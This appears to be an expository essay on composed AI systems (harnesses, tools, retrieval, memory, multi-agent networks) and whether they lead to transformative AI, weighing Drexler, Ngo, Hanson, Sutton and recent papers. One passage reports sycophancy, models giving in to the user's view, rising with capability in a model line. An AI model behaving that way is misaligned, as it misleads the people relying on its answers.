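# Tools, memory and composed systems as a route to transformative AI

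## What a composed AI system is and what is claimed for it

A composed AI system does its task through several interacting parts: calls to one or more language models, tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and stores of documents or notes. Examples range in complexity from a chatbot that can search the web to a coding assistant that edits files, runs the tests and tries again. Some researchers and company heads expect AI to transform the economy mainly through such systems, perhaps with quite small models in them. Others expect most of the change to come from ever larger and better central models.

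### The parts

The central component of a composed AI system is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. It processes text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights (or parameters), the numbers set during training. The weights form a large file, which does not change when the model is used. Willison (2023), in notes on a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a size of 140 gigabytes for Llama 70B, which has 70 billion weights of two bytes each. A small model has up to a few tens of billions of weights and can run on a single machine. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time.

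The context window is the text that a model can read at once, including the reply it is writing. *Context windows*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares it to working memory and gives 1 million tokens as the largest size for the company's models. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so more text is not always better. When a long job nears the limit, the surrounding software can replace older text with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

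A tool call is a request that the model writes and other software carries out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. It receives a description of each tool and its inputs, and it outputs a structured request, such as the name of a search tool and a query. Ordinary code then runs the search and adds the result to the context window.

Retrieval means finding passages in an outside collection and placing them in the context window. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes the usual method. Software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk and the query into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then ranks the chunks by the cosine similarity between each chunk's vector *d* and the query's vector *q*, q·d / (|q||d|), and passes the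 top few to the model along with the query.

Persistent memory is information that a system writes during one task and can use in later ones, without any change to the model's weights. It can be as simple as a folder of text files, as in Anthropic's *Memory tool*. The model requests an operation on a file (view, create, edit, rename, delete), and the developer's application performs it on storage that the developer controls.

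The software that connects these parts is called a harness, or scaffold. It supplies the model's tools, controls what the model sees and remembers, and runs it in a loop. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control, such as a spending limit or an automatic check, that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the harness's whole job as context management, which means giving the model everything useful for the task at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Programmers also use "harness" for the software that scores a model on a benchmark. De Macedo distinguishes the two by timing, since an agent's harness acts during the task and a scoring harness acts after it.

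An agent is a model that works in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. What counts as an agent is less clear for the simplest systems. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call with no outside action as the limiting case of an agent. Two or more agents that exchange messages or share state form a multi-agent system, often with one agent dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

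### One request, step by step

Suppose an officer at a city council asks an agent whether local rents have risen faster than wages since 2021. The harness puts standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the question in the context window. On the first call, the model outputs a request to list the notes folder, which is stored on a disk outside the model. The harness reads the folder and appends the listing to the context window. On the second call, the model requests one of the files, and the harness appends its contents, which record that this office counts only full-time wages. That fact stays in the context window until the job ends, and the file remains on the disk afterward.

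On the third call, the model writes a search query. The statistical reports are in an outside collection of perhaps millions of pages, and the retrieval software copies four passages from it into the context window. The model cannot access the rest. The information about what a rent index is and which words are worth searching for comes from the weights. On the fourth call, the model writes a short program to compute the two growth rates. The harness runs the program in an isolated workspace, where the full tables stay, and only the printed line, rents up 31% and wages up 24%, enters the context. On the fifth call, the model writes a note on which data series to use, and the harness saves it to the disk. On the sixth, the model answers without requesting a tool, and the loop stops.

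The question therefore takes six model calls. The model retains nothing between calls. In the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request contains the original messages, the model's earlier output and the tool results, so the harness sends a longer text every time. The harness can discard that text after the model answers. The weights have not changed, so the note is then all that remains of the work. It will help with next month's question if the harness opens the same folder.

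### Compound AI systems

The term "compound AI system", which means the same as "composed system", comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), a February 2024 post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. The post applied the term to any system that handles AI tasks through several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, retrievers and outside tools. Chen and colleagues later wrote such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. Under their definition, training a model further does not make it a compound system unless it is also combined with other parts. Both definitions are broad. Two calls to the same model qualify under the Berkeley one, so we can infer little about how much composition contributed from the fact that the best results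 come from compound systems.

Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons to expect gains from system design. One is that it can return more for the money than further training. They imagine a model that solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might bring that to 35%, while sampling many programs and testing each one might bring it to 80%. These numbers are hypothetical, but Google's AlphaCode 2 used a similar approach. It generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, filtered them, and matched the 85th percentile of human contestants. It helps a great deal that a computer can easily test a program, which it can't do with a legal opinion.

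Another reason is that a model's training data stop at a fixed date and are equally open to every user, whereas retrieval can bring in current data and respect each user's file permissions. The other two reasons are control and price. A system can filter a model's output or attach citations. It can also cost less to run than the best model, as GitHub Copilot did by using carefully tuned smaller models for inline code suggestions, or spend far more on a question that justifies it. Both are good reasons to build a system even when it is no more capable than the model inside it. The post predicted that compound systems would stay in the lead even as models improved.

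### What "transformative" means

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a more detailed version, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

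- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The definition concerns a system's effects rather than its internal design, so a composed system could meet it, as could a system that lacks many human abilities. The bar is very high. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most readers took the term to mean a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world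 wars. A ten-point gain on a benchmark, whatever its source, falls far short of a change that large.

### Three claims

People who say that the future of AI lies in composed systems may mean quite different things.

The harness claim is the modest claim that a surrounding system can raise what a given model can do. Researchers test it by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing the software around them. A higher score supports the claim, and the support is stronger if the rival designs were allowed the same amount of computation, usually measured in tokens. If the advantage disappears when the simpler design is allowed as much computation, the gain came from the extra computation rather than the design. A surrounding system may not help on every task, and Anthropic advises developers to begin with the simplest design and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results.

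The small-model claim is that a system of small models can match a large one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described an extreme version. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that his ideal is "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with every tool imaginable and 1 trillion tokens of context, a million times as many as Claude's largest window. He added that OpenAI was not about to ship one. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* reports him saying that it would not matter whether the model itself held the relevant knowledge. Karpathy's "cognitive core" is a similar design, which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes as a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability. Both designs move knowledge out of the weights but keep reasoning in them, and Altman's tiny model would be superhuman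 at reasoning even without tools. Building a better harness would not settle whether training can fit so much skill into so few weights.

A fair test of the small-model claim gives the large model the same tools and notes as the small models. The claim gains support if the small models still match the large model over a broad range of tasks. Matching a large model that has no tools supports only the harness claim. Evidence from routing can also mislead. Anthropic describes systems that send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a more capable model, which saves money but still relies on the large model for whatever the small one cannot do.

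The composition claim, the ambitious one, is that transformative capability would come mainly from composition. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to it with the idea that a "patchwork AGI" may come first, meaning that artificial general intelligence would first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper says only that this may happen. It defines AGI as AI able to do any task that humans can routinely do, which is a more demanding standard than Karnofsky's, and cites Eric Drexler's model of AI services as one precedent. *Position* (2026) more confidently presents agentic systems as a foreseeable path to AGI and argues that scaling up a single model brings diminishing returns at prohibitive cost.

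As evidence, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks of agents that routinely solve, across many fields, tasks that no member can solve alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the members may lack only tools. In their example, a financial report, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs code on them, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary. No agent has all the tools needed for the job, but a single model that had them might do it perfectly well. It would be stronger evidence if systems built around today's models, with their weights frozen, kept improving for years as tools, notes and coordination improved, because the gains would then clearly come from composition.

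The opposite pattern would be a new model in a simple loop outperforming the most elaborate system built around its predecessor. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, treats innovations in compound systems as early indicators of what frontier models will do later. When that happens, a technique first used in the harness is later trained into the model's weights. Anthropic's tools are a small example. The company trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its formats for file editing and memory, and Claude uses these more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. How to divide the credit between model and system is then partly a matter of convention.

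*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports secondhand that adding agents yields roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer, and that one researcher attributes under 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Both figures are evidence against networks of agents, but much weaker evidence against composition in general, because a single agent that works for hours with tools and notes is also a composed system.

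Each of these claims can be true or false separately. Suppose a harness raises a small model's score on some test from 20% to 40%, and a large model's from 50% to 75%. The harness claim holds for both models, but the small-model claim fails because 40% is below even the large model's score without the harness. If next year's large model then scores 85% in a bare loop, better training has raised the score more than the harness did, which counts against the composition claim on this test too. The composition claim could also be true without the small-model claim, since a transformative system might need many frontier models working together.

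### Three contrasts

Much of the confusion comes from comparisons that change more than one thing. One example compares a single model call with many. Zaharia and colleagues cite Google's results for its Gemini model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With five worked examples in the prompt, Gemini scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored under similar prompting. Google also sampled 32 answers per question, each with its reasoning written out, and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. (The simpler method of always taking the most common of several independent answers is called self-consistency.) Gemini then scored 90.04%, above GPT-4's score. This comparison changed both the number of calls and the style of prompt, and it didn't involve a small model.

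A model's size is a matter of its weights and is independent of the number of calls. A system can call a small model once or a frontier model thousands of times for a single job.

Composed systems also differ in whether their parts have one owner or many. Tomašev and colleagues picture a decentralised economy in which agents with different skills delegate tasks to one another and buy what they lack. A company that runs a thousand copies of its own frontier model has a large multi-agent system, but not an economy of this kind. Having many owners matters a good deal for oversight, since no single developer can test the whole network before release, but it doesn't directly indicate how capable the system is.

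### Kinds of evidence

Economic and engineering arguments can explain why composition might be a route to transformative AI and what that route depends on, but they cannot establish how far it leads. Proofs provide firmer evidence about narrower questions. A proof can establish that a certain type of model, at any size, cannot solve some class of problems without an outside tool or memory, but not how often real work runs into that limit. The best evidence of a component's effect is a controlled experiment that changes only that component and keeps the model's weights fixed, though the result is established only for the models and tasks tested.

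Comparisons of whole systems are closer to what people care about, but they are harder to interpret because prompts, tools and spending tend to change together. Deployed systems show what customers will pay for and what works outside the laboratory, but there is usually no version without the harness to compare them with. Much of the case for the composition claim depends on estimates of how much the surrounding system contributes and what months-long projects would require. Those estimates have to extrapolate from far smaller tasks, because nobody has yet observed a transition of the size Karnofsky had in mind.

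## The arguments for and against a route through composition

### Drexler's AI services

The composition claim is older than today's language models. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave it a book-length statement at a time when studies of advanced AI usually assumed a single agent pursuing goals of its own. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence belongs to a large and growing collection of AI systems. Each system provides a service, meaning that it does a bounded kind of task, such as translating text or testing software. The argument has four steps:

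1. People value an AI system for the tasks it does, so a forecast should concern services, whatever machinery provides them.
2. AI research and development is itself a set of tasks. Specialised systems can take these over one by one, and no single system has to do them all.
3. Once they have taken over enough of them, the collection can develop new services on request. A collection that can acquire any skill its users need has general intelligence in practice.
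4. General capability can therefore arrive without a general agent. Agents may still exist, as one kind of product among others.

Drexler supports the third step by separating learning from competence. A human professional uses the same brain to learn a job and to do it, but one AI system can train another, which then does the job without learning anything more. The collection of systems gains a skill without any of them having to modify itself.

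The argument depends mostly on its claim about research. If AI research includes work that no bounded service can do, such as judging which results matter, then people must do that work, and progress is limited to their pace. The argument also supports harnesses less than it may seem to. Drexler's collection of services grows because it keeps producing new systems, which today mostly means training new models. The argument gives no reason to expect that a system built around one fixed model will keep improving, and it doesn't depend on the parts being small.

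Drexler revisited the model in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its abstract picture fitted events quite well, but the technology had surprised him. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and instead one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one model to many roles with prompts and further training. One of his arguments had been that a single general agent would have to combine a great many functions in one system. Language models showed that training can do this, which he thought weakened the argument significantly, though not decisively. He still expected the most versatile services to work by coordinating other models.

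### Tasks that do not split, and faculties that tasks share

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, set out his doubts about it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that many complex tasks do not separate cleanly into subtasks, and gave the example of writing that post. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time, and the impression changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the post, because whatever passed between them would have to contain most of it.

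Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have many modules, but he doubted that people could specify the modules' roles, or even understand them, without making the system much worse than one that had learned its own internal structure. Drexler's model needs services with known tasks, so this objection applies to it directly. It applies less to a single agent with a search engine and a notes folder, because that agent keeps its understanding of the job in one context window and sends out only narrow requests.

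Ngo's other objection was that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is cheaper to build those once, in a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly. The history of language models since 2019 favours Ngo, as Drexler largely grants in his own reassessment. Reading a contract and debugging a program share enough of the same abilities that one model can do both. Shared faculties are a reason to put a capable general model in the system, but they don't make the other parts redundant. The model still needs an outside connection to reach information such as last week's prices or a company's private files.

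The overseer, the part of a composed system that assigns the work, may also need to be close to a general agent, because combining services to do a new task requires a broad understanding of the world. Ngo guessed that Drexler would break the overseer down into bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well systems divided this way can compete. If the overseer does need that broad understanding, a composed system can be no better at unfamiliar work than its best planner, and progress would depend on the central model.

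Ngo expected unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would try harder to improve themselves. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar view because deep learning systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had repeatedly beaten systems that engineers had built from separate stages. But Shah thought services would come before a general agent, since structured approaches tend to arrive sooner and need less computation. Ngo was also sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system existed. Such services would already be transformative under Karnofsky's definition, which counts AI that does most paid work. Both critics' dispute with Drexler is therefore mostly about what comes afterward.

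In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes both critics and treats the disagreement as a question about firms. He calls a service lumpy when it covers many tasks that separate suppliers would do much less efficiently. Economists have long studied the same question as "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected one firm to dominate each industry, but most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow so large. Hanson suspected that people who expect one big unstructured AI are making the same mistake, and added that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure.

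The comparison with firms is useful because it turns a dispute about the nature of intelligence into one about costs. But a firm that takes on a new line of business seldom gets better at its old ones, whereas a model trained on code may get better at other kinds of reasoning. Where training on one skill improves others, the most efficient size for a single model may be much larger than the comparison suggests.

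### Agents, tools and the "Bitter Lesson"

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs, which only compute answers for a person to act on, would lose out to agent AIs, which act by themselves. One reason he gave was that a person who must approve every step slows the work down, so economic competition rewards whoever removes that person. The other was that agents would be more intelligent. A system that chooses actions can choose which data to learn from, how much computation to spend on a problem and when to consult an outside program, and all of these choices improve its answers.

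Branwen's account counts against Drexler's hope that bounded services under human direction would be enough. It is still compatible with composition, because the agent that prevails in it uses tools and is therefore a composed system with a capable model in charge.

The more common objection to elaborate designs comes from Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while and then held progress back. The methods that eventually worked best in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision were general ones, especially search and learning, that improve as computation gets cheaper.

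Many harnesses have a programmer's theory of the task built into them, which is what Sutton warned about. For example, the programmer may decide that one agent plans, another writes and a third criticises. If a better model would divide the work differently, or not divide it at all, these fixed roles get in its way. *Position* favours agentic systems but makes much the same criticism, that most current frameworks are fixed pipelines based on human assumptions.

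Other kinds of composition belong with the methods that succeeded in Sutton's history. A chess program that searches millions of positions and scores each one with an evaluation function has several interacting parts, as does AlphaCode 2, which filters many candidate programs. Both use extra computation to get better results without encoding how an expert would solve the problem. Access to a code interpreter or a large document collection is similarly general, since the model can choose what to run or read.

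The essay is therefore best read as a prediction about which parts of a harness will last. Hand-written plans and fixed roles should disappear as models learn to plan for themselves. Exact computation, current data and records kept after a task ends should remain, because more training doesn't supply them. The essay's lesson is also about the long run, and a hand-built system that leads for only three years could still do much economically important work in that time.

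Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, disagrees about planning and self-control. He holds that a language model is a store of patterns and that further training, including training on long chains of reasoning, does not turn it into a deliberate reasoner. He argues that it needs a layer above it that draws out the relevant patterns, checks that the reasoning supports the answer, keeps a record of commitments, and decides when to assert, revise or refuse. One experiment shows how strongly context can steer a model. After two worked examples in which the minus sign meant addition, every frontier model he tested answered 11 instead of 5 to "8 - 3".

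That result supports the harness claim, since what surrounds a question changes the answer, but it doesn't show that the controlling layer has to stay outside the weights. For that, Chang relies on failures that persist in trained reasoning models. One example is sycophancy (giving in to the user's view), which rose with capability across the GPT-5 line and reached a rate of 11.4% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and a trend within one product line is weak evidence for a permanent limit.

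### Patchwork AGI and the price of a transaction

The patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues holds that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills. The argument for it rests largely on cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough (others give the same reason for using small models inside agents). This creates demand for many specialised agents, and developers focus on routers and orchestrators that send each task to the right one. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less.

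This is a plausible account of how an AI economy might look, but a weaker account of where new capability comes from. Like routing, a market in which cheap agents do easy jobs saves money without adding ability. For the hypothesis to hold, there must be tasks that no single agent can do at any price. Tomašev and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that single agents fall short: current models have uneven skills, and most have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. (The time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time.) The time horizon figure quickly became dated. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put one model at 16 hours or more, which is about the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure.

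The hypothesis also depends on how easily agents can deal with one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to two standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents find and call tools and other agents. They suggest that such standards may matter as much as the skills of the individual agents. If the transaction costs of deploying agents stay high, the network stays sparse and general capability comes late or not at all, but if standards reduce those costs almost to zero, adoption could be very fast. Adoption may start more slowly, as it did with electricity and computers, when firms first spent heavily on reorganising and measured productivity dipped before it rose. The final step could still be sudden if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at dividing and assigning work.

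A protocol makes transactions easier by setting the format of a request, but the buyer must still check whether the other agent did the work properly, which is Hanson's problem of contracts. Delegation saves a lot of effort when the result is a program that can be checked with tests, but little when it is a legal analysis that takes almost as long to check as to write.

Two of the advantages AI agents have under the hypothesis conflict. Copies of one model should coordinate well, because they share the same training and can exchange information very quickly. But they also share the same weaknesses, and a patchwork needs members with different strengths. Giving each copy different tools or documents restores some variety, but it is uncertain whether this is enough.

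*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a later stage. It describes four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, defined as a system more capable than large organisations of people. On one path, many AGI agents form collectives, such as fully automated companies or markets. This path starts with human-level agents, so it is not evidence that weaker parts can add up to a human-level whole.

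Human groups gain from working in parallel and from specialising. Genewein and colleagues judge that today's groups of AI agents often gain only from working in parallel, because the "specialists" are usually one general model with different prompts. They consider it an open question whether such a uniform group can achieve more than its members do separately. They also describe how specialisation could reinforce itself. It saves resources, which can be used to run more agents, and a larger group has room for narrower specialists. People seem to have gained a lot in this way, but Genewein and colleagues say there are arguments both for and against AI doing the same.

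### What the case for specialists assumes about routing

*Position* argues mathematically that a system of specialists learns far more efficiently than one general model. It treats the real world as K distinct kinds of task. The input has D dimensions, roughly the number of independent ways inputs can vary, but each kind of task involves at most d of them. With N training examples, the general model's error shrinks roughly as N^(-1/D). The specialists share the examples equally, and each one's error shrinks as (N/K)^(-1/d). Since d is much smaller than D, the specialists improve much faster.

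A small example shows how large the claimed advantage is. Suppose D = 10, d = 2, there are five kinds of task and a million examples, and all the unknown constants equal 1. The general model's error is 1,000,000^(-1/10), or about 0.25. Each specialist has 200,000 examples and an error of about 0.0022, so the five errors add up to about 0.011, less than a twentieth of the general model's error.

This calculation assumes that every task reaches the right specialist, so routing error is negligible. *Position* then estimates that error as the chance of choosing the wrong specialist multiplied by the damage from that choice. For a neural network router, the chance of a wrong choice grows as √(K/M), where M is the number of examples used to train the router. With M = 10,000, the chance in the small case is about 2.2%. The paper's formula for the damage, 1 - 1/√K, gives 0.55, so routing adds about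 0.012, which roughly doubles the total error but still leaves the specialists far ahead.

The paper suggests that examples for the router could be practically unlimited, since agents get constant feedback from the world. But that feedback usually shows only how the chosen specialist did, not how the others would have done. The derivation also accounts for routing mistakes but not for the time, money or tokens that extra calls and messages use.

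A further result is that there is a best number of specialists, because finer specialisation reduces one source of error while routing increases another. The formula as written does not guarantee this, because its specialist term, K·C/N^(1/d), where C is a constant, rises with K unless dividing the work more finely also lowers d by making each task simpler.

The comparison with the general model matters more than these details. The derivation calculates that model's learning rate from all ten dimensions, although it assumes that every real task involves only two. A single network that discovered this structure during training would also learn at the faster rate, and most of the specialists' advantage would disappear. Many large models also do some routing internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and *Position* counts this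 design as a case of its routing theory. The argument therefore shows that specialisation is valuable under certain conditions, but not that the specialists need to be separate agents.

### A model of teams

*Organizing Intelligence* uses economics to study the same questions, and its model shows clearly what a team needs to succeed. In the model, every worker, human or AI, has a skill level for each kind of task and a separate one for coordination. Task skills determine how productive a team of a given size is, while coordination skill determines how productivity changes as the team grows.

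The paper's example has two task skills, coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores a and b, which is 2/(1/a + 1/b). The harmonic mean stays low when either score is low, which is appropriate if every product needs both code and documentation. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. Together they average 5 at each skill, so their competence is 5. The pair is nearly three times as competent as either member alone, even though neither member's skills have improved.

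The output per member of a team of m workers is then

competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c-1)

where c is the team's average coordination skill. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work more finely, which is large at first and then levels off. The last factor combines what members gain by building on one another's work with the attention they lose by keeping track of more colleagues. When c is below 1, the loss is greater and the factor shrinks as the team grows. Output per member is highest at a size of 1.75/(1-c) - 1. The coders and writers have c = 0.75, so their best team has six members.

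| Team | Competence | Members | Output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 6 | 13.8 |
| Six coders and six writers | 5 | 12 | 13.2 |

Most of the gain comes from mixing the skills. Doubling the mixed team from six to twelve makes each member slightly less productive, so two teams of six produce more than one team of twelve. Better skills would raise the output in every row of the table, but only better coordination would change the best team size, which is six. The paper also adds a coordinator, who scores 1 at both tasks and 0.97 at coordination. Alone she would produce about 2.3 units, but adding her to a mixed team of six raises its total output by about 8 units.

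The formula can also be used to compare this team with copies of a general AI model. Suppose the model scores 4 at both skills. Its competence is 4, more than twice that of any coder or writer, but six copies with c = 0.75 produce only 11.0 each, less than the mixed team. Copies of a model that scored above 5 at both skills would produce more than the mixed team. The weaker model would also do so if its copies coordinated better. With c = 0.9, sixteen copies produce 15.6 each. If c exceeds 1, there is no best team size, and each new member makes all the others more productive. *Organizing Intelligence* calls this supercooperative AI and leaves open whether or when AI will reach that level. Copies of one model could have an advantage, since they can pass on their complete working state and share a single objective, but the paper cites tests in which current agents lose context at handoffs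 and often do worse in groups.

The paper stresses that these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The gain from mixing depends on the choice of average. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would already score 5 and a partner would add nothing. The example also assumes that nobody is good at both skills. That is reasonable for people, who have limited time to learn, but a developer can try to train one model to score 9 at both, which would easily beat the mixed team. Six copies of a model that codes well and writes badly are no better than six coders. In the paper, complementary skills mainly explain why human teams can hold out against an AI that is more competent than the average person. A composed AI system would gain in the same way only if its parts differed in ways that are hard to combine in one model through training.

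### The questions that evidence could settle

Most of these disagreements depend on facts about work and current models, such as how well valuable tasks divide. If a quarter of a project must be done in sequence, an unlimited number of agents can finish it at most four times as fast as one agent. Ngo's essay is an example of work that hardly divides at all, while searching a thousand documents for a name divides almost perfectly. The composition claim depends on how much of each kind of work real occupations contain, especially research, which Drexler's argument relies on.

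Coordination also adds overhead. Agents use tokens to send messages, lose context when they hand work to one another, and must check the work they get back. Measuring this overhead requires comparing systems that use the same amount of computation.

How competent each part has to be also matters. *Position* models the success of a chain of agents as the product of their separate chances. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time; at 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. A single agent that works through ten steps has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer one agent to several. Reliable checks help a great deal. If a test catches every failure and the agent gets one more try at each failed step, the chain with 95% steps succeeds about 98% of the time. Weaker models can therefore make up a dependable system where mistakes are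 easy to detect, as in programming, but elsewhere each part has to be good enough to get the work right the first time.

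## What tools add to a model: proofs and experiments

The simplest composed system is one model with one tool. Researchers have used both proofs and experiments to study what the tool adds, and the answer depends heavily on which of the model's limits the tool removes.

### Which tools extend what a model can compute

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which tools enlarge the set of problems a fixed model can solve at all. The proofs cover recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward an internal state of fixed size. A state of B bits can take at most 2^B values, so the model is a finite-state machine, and earlier text can affect what it does next only through its current state. One bit is enough to check whether a string contains an even number of ones. But no finite-state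 machine can check, for strings of every length, whether the second half repeats the first, because it would have to remember a first half of any length.

If the tool also has a finite memory and fixed lists of commands and replies, a slightly larger model can do without it. The larger model tracks its own state and the state the tool would be in, and works out what each command would have returned. For a tool with |M| possible states, this takes about log₂|M| extra bits, or roughly ten bits for 1,024 states. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display is a tool of this kind, so it adds almost nothing to what is solvable in principle. This comparison excludes effort and reliability, which are the reasons people use calculators.

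Other tools have memory with no fixed limit, such as the tape of cells that Zubić and colleagues use. The model reads the symbol in the current cell, looks up in its fixed rules what to write there and whether to move one cell left or right, issues those commands, and repeats. For every algorithm, there is a finite model that can carry it out this way, a property that computer scientists call Turing completeness.

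Without a tool, a model needs at least 2^n internal states to compare two strings of n bits, read one after the other. If two different first strings left it in the same state, it would give the same answer for both, even when the second string matched only one of them. With the tape, one small model can compare strings of any length. But 2^n states amount to only n bits of memory, and a model with a gigabyte of internal state has eight billion bits, so ordinary work comes nowhere near this limit.

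Most language models are transformers, which read the whole context window for each new token, and these proofs do not cover them directly. A model that reads a bounded length of text is also equivalent to a finite-state machine. But Dale Schuurmans had already obtained a result similar to these proofs for a transformer in 2023. He showed that Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could simulate a universal Turing machine when the surrounding software gave it a read-write memory and a fixed set of prompts. He did not change the model's weights.

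Both results prove that a suitable set of rules exists, and in both the researchers wrote the rules by hand. They don't show whether a model trained on text will learn to use a memory this way, and Zubić and colleagues explicitly do not address learning, noise or speed. The results also don't show that a small model is enough for hard work. In one construction, the model needs only about log B bits of changing state to simulate a machine with B states, but it also has to contain a fixed description of that machine, which grows as B log B. The tape replaces working memory, but the knowledge of what to do still has to come from the model or from someone who writes it down.

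### Facts in the weights and facts looked up

Storage is a more practical limit. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model answering from its weights alone needs a number of parameters at least proportional to the number of facts it stores. A fact here consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and a country. The limit follows from counting the possible sets of facts. If each of F facts can have any of V values, there are V^F possible sets, and the model needs a different setting of its weights for each one. That takes F × log₂V bits, or ten billion bits for a billion facts with 1,024 possible values each.

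A model of fixed size can answer questions about any number of people if it can query a database. It only has to copy the name and attribute into a query, then copy the reply into its answer.

Odonnat, Houliston and colleagues (2026) presented the accompanying experiments in a talk with the same title. They trained small models from scratch on sets of roughly ten to 100,000 facts and looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them. The required size rose in proportion to the number of facts when models had no database, but stopped growing beyond a certain number of facts when they had one.

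When there were few facts, models with access to the database still memorised the answers, and they did badly on databases with new contents. With more facts, they learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen. The proof doesn't address learning, but these results suggest that a model learns to rely on a tool when memorising becomes harder than using the tool.

The same researchers also trained existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on new facts. Training the facts into the weights lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Teaching the models to use the database largely preserved those scores and took far fewer training steps.

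*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, estimates that a language model can store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could then hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

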